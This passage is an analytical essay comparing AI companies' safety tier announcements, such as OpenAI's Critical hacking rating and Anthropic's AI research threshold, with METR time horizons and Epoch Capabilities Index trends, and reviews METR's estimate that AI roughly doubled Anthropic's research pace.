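Gemini 4 followed in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but with "no significant end-to-end acceleration". This suggests that Argon fell short of the CCL for accelerating AI research. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another version as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. That phrase only compares Carbon with other models, and a model can be better at hacking than all the others without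 reaching the cybersecurity CCL.

### Three models and three rankings

The models' ranking depends on the counting rule, even when the facts about each model are agreed. The table scores three models from August and September 2026 in biology and hacking only. GPT-6 Astra was High in biology and Critical in hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had set off two alerts. In the "highest level" column, an alert counts as 1, a company's lower tier as 2 and its upper tier as 3.

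| Model | Domains with an alert or tier | Highest level | Tiers reached, ignoring alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Counting domains ties Gemini with Astra, ahead of Mythos. Ranking by the highest level reached puts Gemini last. Counting every threshold passed gives Astra three points, because a model that reaches Critical has also passed High, and this makes its lead look much larger. If the index counted only capabilities that the company had clearly shown in tests, Astra would keep one point, for hacking, and the other two models would probably have none.

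Mythos 5.1 also scores lower because Anthropic has no hacking tier. Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model over its hacking ability, so Mythos 5.1 would very likely have earned a second point under OpenAI's definitions. The values of 1, 2 and 3 are also arbitrary, because the companies' tiers establish at most an order, not equal steps between levels.

Two companies can give models of similar general ability different labels. Google DeepMind's model card lists Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 56 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 55 for Claude Sonnet 5. On LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, Gemini scored 82.1% and Sonnet 5 scored 80.1%. On the harder part of a bioinformatics test, Gemini scored 43.5% and Sonnet 5 scored 34.1%. Yet Anthropic gives Sonnet 5 the same safeguards as models it treats as able to help with known weapons, while Google DeepMind ruled out Gemini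 reaching either of its biological levels. These tests cover ordinary research, not weapons, and Google DeepMind chose which results to publish. Even so, the different labels probably reflect the two companies' rules more than the models' knowledge of biology.

### Missing models and late reports

Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted safety frameworks. A developer without one contributes no tiers to the index, however capable its models are. For instance, Moonshot AI described Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with a test score, and a forecaster would have to guess the corresponding tier.

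Developers that trail the leaders may also have good reason to report little. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, starts with preliminary tests that require few resources. A company could follow it responsibly and publish no result on weapons until its models had improved a great deal. In an index, that company would get the same zero as one that had tested nothing.

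A combined index might also include an unreleased OpenAI model but miss an equally capable one from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before a new model's first outside release, but may skip it for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated material risk to the public, but makes no similar promise to inform the public. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its concerns about Astra while the model was still in development.

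Late reports, even thorough ones, also put crossings in the wrong month of an index, because the recorded date then depends on how fast a company publishes. In August 2025, British lawmakers complained about the delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and criticised a "minimal" model card with no substantive detail on outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments.

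### Comparing and harmonising the frameworks

Several groups have compared companies' frontier AI safety policies. METR's survey of common elements in these policies covers provisions that the companies share, such as capability thresholds and protections for model weights. Two companies can share a provision and still set very different thresholds, so the survey cannot be used to convert one company's tier into another's.

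*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines whether an outsider can follow the reasoning in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Clear reasoning helps readers decide how far to trust an announcement, but a well-argued document may describe a weak model. A company that tests thoroughly may even report more threshold crossings than one that has better models but tests them less carefully.

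Attempts to harmonise the frameworks have mostly produced common procedures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and includes standards for qualified testers, adequate resources and independent assessors. The European Union's code of practice gives its signatories a common list of major risks to assess but lets them define their own tiers. Anthropic would like independent bodies to judge developers' safety arguments and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, because one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

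The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has come closer to a common test. It coordinated and helped fund a trial by Panoplia Laboratories of how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work. This was probably the trial that Active Site later published. In the published trial, everyone in the AI group could use models from three companies, so we can't use the result to rank the companies.

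A trial comparing the companies' models would need a separate group for each one. Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 350 people per group, so a trial with three models and an internet-only group would need about 1,400 people. Detecting smaller differences between the models would take even more.

### What would make pooling possible

For a biological index, the companies would have to agree on who the user is, what help that person already has, and how much harm counts. They would also need the same tests and the same rule for inconclusive results. Someone would have to apply the definition to older models too, or the index would start with a burst of crossings on the day the companies adopted it.

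Tests of hacking ability would be easier to standardise. An outside laboratory could give every model the same targets, tools and budget, and publish the scores along with any tier. British and American government testers already did something like this when they compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models. The laboratory would have to replace targets as models solved them or learned about them in training, and test some models on both the old and new sets so that scores could be compared between them.

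Until then, a forecaster can compare successive models from one company if the definition and tests stay the same. For example, Deep Think can be compared with Gemini 3 Pro on the 12 hard hacking challenges, but not on the biological alert. Across companies, scores on shared benchmarks and results from the same outside tester are better evidence than the number of tiers each company has announced.

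## Whether the tiers add anything to benchmark and task-length trends

Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores, but not tiers. A tier is therefore useful to them only if it changes a prediction that already accounts for the benchmarks. Many AGI forecasts start from METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a tier would have to improve on predictions based on those trends.

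### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

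A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

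The tasks are tidier than most office work because they have clear goals that software can check. People attempting them start with about as much background as a new hire. Horizons also vary widely between fields. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might have had a horizon of three minutes or less on those tasks.

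Individual task-length estimates are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Estimates for the same model can also change when METR revises its tasks or analysis. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

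The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

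However, equal multiples of task length may not be equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

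### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI combined 37 benchmarks into one score as of spring 2026. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the published results to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models' scores can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. This also lets Epoch AI add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

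The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and nobody has established what score would amount to AGI. A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics tests alone but 164 on the software tests, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

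A model can also lead the index and still fall short at an employee's work. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any model. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### The latest figures

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Others tried to work around this limit. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index to estimate 33.8 hours for the model as launched. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested more than 40 hours, because Mythos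 Preview had completed two of three research tasks that would each take an expert longer than that.

After adding much longer tasks, METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

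METR also tested models on work that software cannot easily grade. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Results from inside the companies are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from index scores with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters who read the METR trend as a measure of ordinary research work will therefore expect too much, at least for now.

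### The announcements against the trends

The table lists the main tier announcements alongside both measures. It leaves out Google DeepMind's two alerts and includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted without giving it a tier. Where a cell names another model, the figure is for that model, which came out at about the same time, and is only a rough guide. The 2025 time horizons come from METR's original set of tasks.

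| Announcement | Date | Time horizon | ECI | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3: Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 80 minutes | – | Slightly below |
| High in biology: ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 137 minutes (GPT-5) | 150 (GPT-5) | About on it |
| High in hacking: GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | – | On it or slightly above |
| No tier: Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 161 (outside estimate) | On the field's trend, above Anthropic's |
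| Critical in hacking: GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | 166 | On it |
| CB-1: Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | About on it |
| AI research threshold: Anthropic | November 2026 | No single model | No single model | Anthropic's trend already faster |

Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, did not have the longest time horizon. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, had reached 92 minutes, according to figures collected by the forum user tdko. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes that August.

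Astra's general ability was almost exactly what the trends predicted. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 166 in September 2026, which is what Astra scored. Similarly, a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every four months would reach about 40 hours by September. Someone who knew only these trends would have predicted Astra's general ability well without knowing that it would be the first Critical model.

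Mythos Preview is the hardest case to classify. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reported that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both results used the same Anthropic data, and that converting them to Epoch AI's scale only let people compare Mythos with other companies' models. Todd thought Anthropic might have caught up after lagging, which would make Mythos a jump for Anthropic but not for the field. Either way, Anthropic made no tier announcement with it.

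### Before, with or after a change in trend

The 2025 tier announcements came after AI progress had sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons had historically doubled every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps that year. Epoch AI dates the faster trend on its index to early 2024, more than a year before any company in the table announced a tier.

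Scores on Anthropic's own index began to rise 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. But the change came five months after the ASL-3 activation, so on a generous reading, the activation was an early sign of it.

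A change in trend can easily follow a tier announcement by coincidence. From the ASL-3 activation to early December 2026, about four-fifths of all days fell within five months after a tier announcement, so a change on a random day would probably have fallen within that window too.

There are also very few cases to compare. The companies made seven tier announcements in this period, three of them in September 2026, and the trend data contain perhaps two dated changes. With so little data, a statistical test could detect a relationship only if the relationship were almost perfect. The cases so far suggest that announcements tend to follow faster progress, but two changes are too few to establish a pattern.

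### What forecasters use

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes one of the most detailed AGI forecasts. It once called METR's time horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group's original model used time horizons to predict when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

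In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's results for new models. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, 2026).

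By August the group had become less confident in time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially. A METR author writing about the measure's limits noted that changing one parameter for this growth could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050.

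In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers, and they preferred uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in spring 2028, close to his April forecast.

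The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They now expect AI to replace all human researchers at a leading company in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

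They published this on the day of Anthropic's filing about its AI research threshold, but named METR's report as the biggest single influence. Their methods extrapolate research skill, uplift, index scores and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and none uses a safety tier as an input.

Other forecasters also leave out the tiers. In spring 2026, Todd listed what he would watch over the next three months to see whether progress was accelerating: Mythos's 80% time horizon, the index scores of the next big models, Anthropic's revenue, estimates of researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. Forecasters can still use the kind of evidence behind a tier without using the tier itself, as Todd did with an Anthropic survey. The company had asked 18 of its researchers whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague, and one thought it could.

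### How forecasts based on trends have done

AI Digest's survey for 2025 unusually asked the same people to forecast both benchmarks and OpenAI's risk ratings. Respondents forecast the benchmarks much better than the High biological rating, so the rating contained some information the benchmarks lacked, if only about OpenAI's willingness to use the label. The survey did not test whether the rating helped predict later progress.

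In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

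Extending a trend line did not prevent such errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally because the interval was so wide, but she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. By September, Astra had roughly reached her 80th percentile.

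Almost all forecasters started too low, so raising every prediction would have reduced their errors in 2026, whether or not they did it in response to tier announcements. The tiers would improve forecasts only if they showed when to raise them or by how much.

### The case for tiers

Companies can see evidence that the public cannot, and see it earlier. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, almost four weeks before anyone outside the company could use the model. METR's measurements often come later, and in May 2026 it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

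Tier assessments can also remain useful after public benchmarks become too easy. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so a better model has almost no room to improve on that score. A test that requires the model to break into a current browser has no such ceiling, because developers keep fixing flaws and strengthening the software. For hacking, forecasters learned something specific from the Critical designation that they did not learn from Astra's on-trend index score.

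This argument is strongest when the company publishes what the model did. Most of what a forecaster can learn from the Critical designation is in the test results in Astra's system card, such as the 29 hours Astra needed to build a working attack. The label adds only OpenAI's judgment that those results were enough for the designation. If a company announces a tier but keeps the evidence private, outsiders learn more from the label but have less reason to trust it.

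### The case against

A tier reduces what a company knows about a model to a yes or a no. Between o3 in April 2025 and Astra in September 2026, the longest time horizon grew roughly 26-fold, from about an hour and a half to a working week. Anthropic's label stayed at ASL-3 for nearly all of that time.

Tiers also depend on policy, as the rewritten thresholds and Anthropic's lack of a hacking tier show. METR's methods change too, but when METR changed its tasks, it recalculated its estimates for older models, so people could see how much of the difference came from the method. Outsiders cannot recalculate a tier decision this way because companies publish only part of the evidence and rely on judgment for the rest.

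A forecaster who already follows time horizons, the ECI and measured uplift should change their estimate of general progress very little when a company announces a weapons or hacking tier. The tests behind the announcement may still be worth reading closely, because they can show a particular skill improving faster than the average and may describe tasks that no public benchmark includes.

### What would show predictive value

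Waiting for enough announcements to test whether the tiers add anything would take too long. Suppose new models beat the existing trend half the time in general, but 70% of the time after a tier announcement. A researcher would need about 47 announcements, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about ten years at the rate since May 2025, and longer if announcements from the same month count as one.

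Experiments with forecasters could give a quicker answer. Researchers could show two groups the same benchmark results for a set of models and tell only one group which tier each model had reached. Both groups would predict the time horizons and index scores of the developers' next models. If the group that knew the tiers made consistently smaller errors, the tiers would have added information beyond the benchmark results. Researchers would need to recruit people who did not already know the tiers or use unreleased models.

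Researchers could run an easier test with AI Digest's data by comparing respondents who forecast the same benchmark scores for 2025. They could check whether those who expected the High rating made better predictions about 2026 than those who didn't. If so, expecting the rating may have reflected some insight into AI progress that the benchmark forecasts missed.

The most persuasive single result would be a tier announcement for a model that looked ordinary on public tests, followed by unexpectedly fast progress. The closest case is Claude Opus 4, which had a shorter time horizon than o3 when Anthropic activated ASL-3, about five months before Anthropic's progress accelerated. But the activation was a precaution about weapons, and Anthropic had judged that Opus 4 was little better than its predecessor at creative biology. The next such case would count as evidence for tiers only if a forecaster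 used the announcement to predict the acceleration in advance.

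## What the AI research thresholds showed in 2026

Anthropic's AI research threshold is about the pace of AI progress, which people can measure without waiting to see what the next models do. Anthropic assessed automated research in its February and August 2026 Risk Reports. METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon estimates, reviewed both reports and spent the autumn studying data inside the company. The results of that study came out five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so forecasters can compare the announcement with an outside estimate of the same thing.

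### The February report and its staff survey

In its first Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Claude model posed a very low risk of catastrophe, including by automating research. Outsiders could not see much of the evidence. METR noted that the case relied on internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

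METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and thought the survey in particular provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected that Anthropic had asked too few people, given them too few answers to choose from, and framed the questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

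In Anthropic's later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, one researcher in 18 thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague. A sample that small can establish little. Even if the company had picked those 18 at random, a standard calculation would put the share of all its researchers who agreed anywhere from almost none to about 27%. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure researchers' opinions of the model rather than its abilities.

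METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it probably would have disagreed based on the report alone. Since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do this research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any important field. The evaluations are better evidence than the lack of public reports, because a company could automate much of its own research without the public hearing about it.

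METR recommended a bigger survey with finer-grained answers. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of AI progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa used a figure Anthropic had already published to estimate how much AI was helping. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) accepted that this did not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if each line was as useful and concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The obvious weak point is the assumption that the code was as useful and concise as before, because AI could easily write more lines to do the same job.

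Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. In the public version of the report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

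METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it "seems plausible" that the true factor was above two. By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version showed a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

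In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for deciding whether the company has met a threshold, but hardly at all for predicting AGI. Suppose AGI is six years away at the old pace. It would take 3.05 years at 1.97 times that pace and 2.96 years at 2.03 times, a difference of about a month. At 1.3 times the old pace, it would take 4.6 years, over a year and a half longer than at 1.97 times. A reader who knew only that the factor was below two could not tell whether it was 1.3 or 1.97.

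### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

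Anthropic had invited METR to do the work while preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions might affect its future access to companies.

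METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

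When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, which would support a figure closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, making other companies' scores a poorer guide to ability, which would support a figure closer to 1.9.

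Estimates of the acceleration had been rising for weeks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that the Haiku card gave about 1.7. Including recent internal models raised the figure to 1.9. He writes that without the internal models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unlike a single jump, a faster rate would put progress toward AGI further ahead of the old trend every month.

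### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Progress has sped up before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster therefore needs separate evidence about the cause of any speedup, and METR's evidence is mostly not public.

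Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. Complete access had not settled everything for METR, which wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

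Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. If the company had moved compute from safety work to capabilities research, that could have contributed to the acceleration without any help from AI.

The 80% figure makes METR's results comparable with Anthropic's threshold, which requires the pace to be double both the fastest earlier pace and the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72. Subtracting that from 1.9 gives a pace of about 1.18 without AI. The observed pace is therefore 1.9 times the old one but only about 1.6 times the pace without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

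By METR's central figures, Anthropic had not quite doubled its pace on either comparison, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it may have. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

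Cotra's main argument was that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Researchers mainly improve methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra suggested 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 3 if methods normally account for half of all progress, and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds.

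Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, and that the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. On that assumption, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the rate and nine times as fast to triple it.

The table applies this model to several possible speed-ups, assuming that methods account for half of normal progress and that compute for training and experiments grows as usual.

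| Speed-up of researchers | Pace of improvement in methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary speed-up after several months may be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. Staff at Anthropic informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as fast.

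The match between 10 and 12 is less convincing than it looks, because METR had criticised staff surveys of this kind in February. The estimate also depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, a threefold improvement in methods would require researchers to be only about five times as fast. Kwa's July estimate doesn't contradict Cotra's, since his was a minimum and covered only coding agents at an earlier date. But if the speed-up were only twofold, it would have raised overall progress by only about a fifth.

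METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could come soon. A person who directs many AI agents may work many times faster and still be needed to choose the problems. By definitions of AGI that require AI to replace people, Anthropic had not yet reached AGI in AI research, the field where its models help most.

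### The filing and the Mythos 5.2 system card

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. On 10 November, it announced in a second amendment that it had done so. This would have been little surprise to investors who had read the first amendment, or to people following the subject, who had already seen METR's results.

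The company based the determination on its expected pace. A day earlier, it had judged in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that this one model fell short of the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to the passage Zinner quotes. Both statements can be true, as some illustrative numbers show.

Suppose Anthropic is making progress at 1.9 times the old rate with its current models and expects models due over the next six months to raise this to 2.3 times. The system card would be right that no existing model has doubled the pace, and the filing would be right that the company expects the pace to double. Both can be right because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

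The rate of progress is also hard to attribute to a single model, because a year's improvement comes from several successive models and from the staff and chips Anthropic had that year. It makes sense for a company to count expected acceleration if it wants time to strengthen its security before progress doubles.

It is less clear what changed after August. The July policy already counted expected progress when Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The company may have become more confident about its next models, or given more weight to the word "expect" in November than in the summer. The redactions prevent outsiders from knowing which.

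For a forecaster who had already read METR's assessment, the new information in the filing was that Anthropic, which had access to the hidden evidence, expected the pace to at least double. That expectation is some evidence, because the company knows more about its next models than anyone else does. But it could be wrong, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to disclose a possible risk to investors even when it is unsure.

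### How this fits with OpenAI's and Epoch AI's evidence

OpenAI, by contrast, judged in September that GPT-6 Astra did not reach even the High tier for AI self-improvement, which requires a model to help every researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. If Claude made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, it would presumably meet that requirement easily, yet Astra scored slightly higher than the best public Claude model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time.

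One possible explanation is that Anthropic's internal models are considerably better at research than those it has released. Another is that its staff overestimate how much the models help them. OpenAI's test could also be too narrow, since it used real bugs from the company's research and fixing bugs is only part of a research engineer's job. Or its threshold could be too high. The two companies would have to run the same test on each other's models to find out. For now, Astra's rating is a reason to be cautious about the tenfold figure. It has less bearing on the doubling of progress, which METR estimated mainly from benchmark scores and data from inside a different company.

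An index of AI research tiers would show that Anthropic crossed a threshold and OpenAI did not, but the two companies were judging different things. OpenAI was assessing how much one existing model could help, while Anthropic was predicting the pace of its own work.

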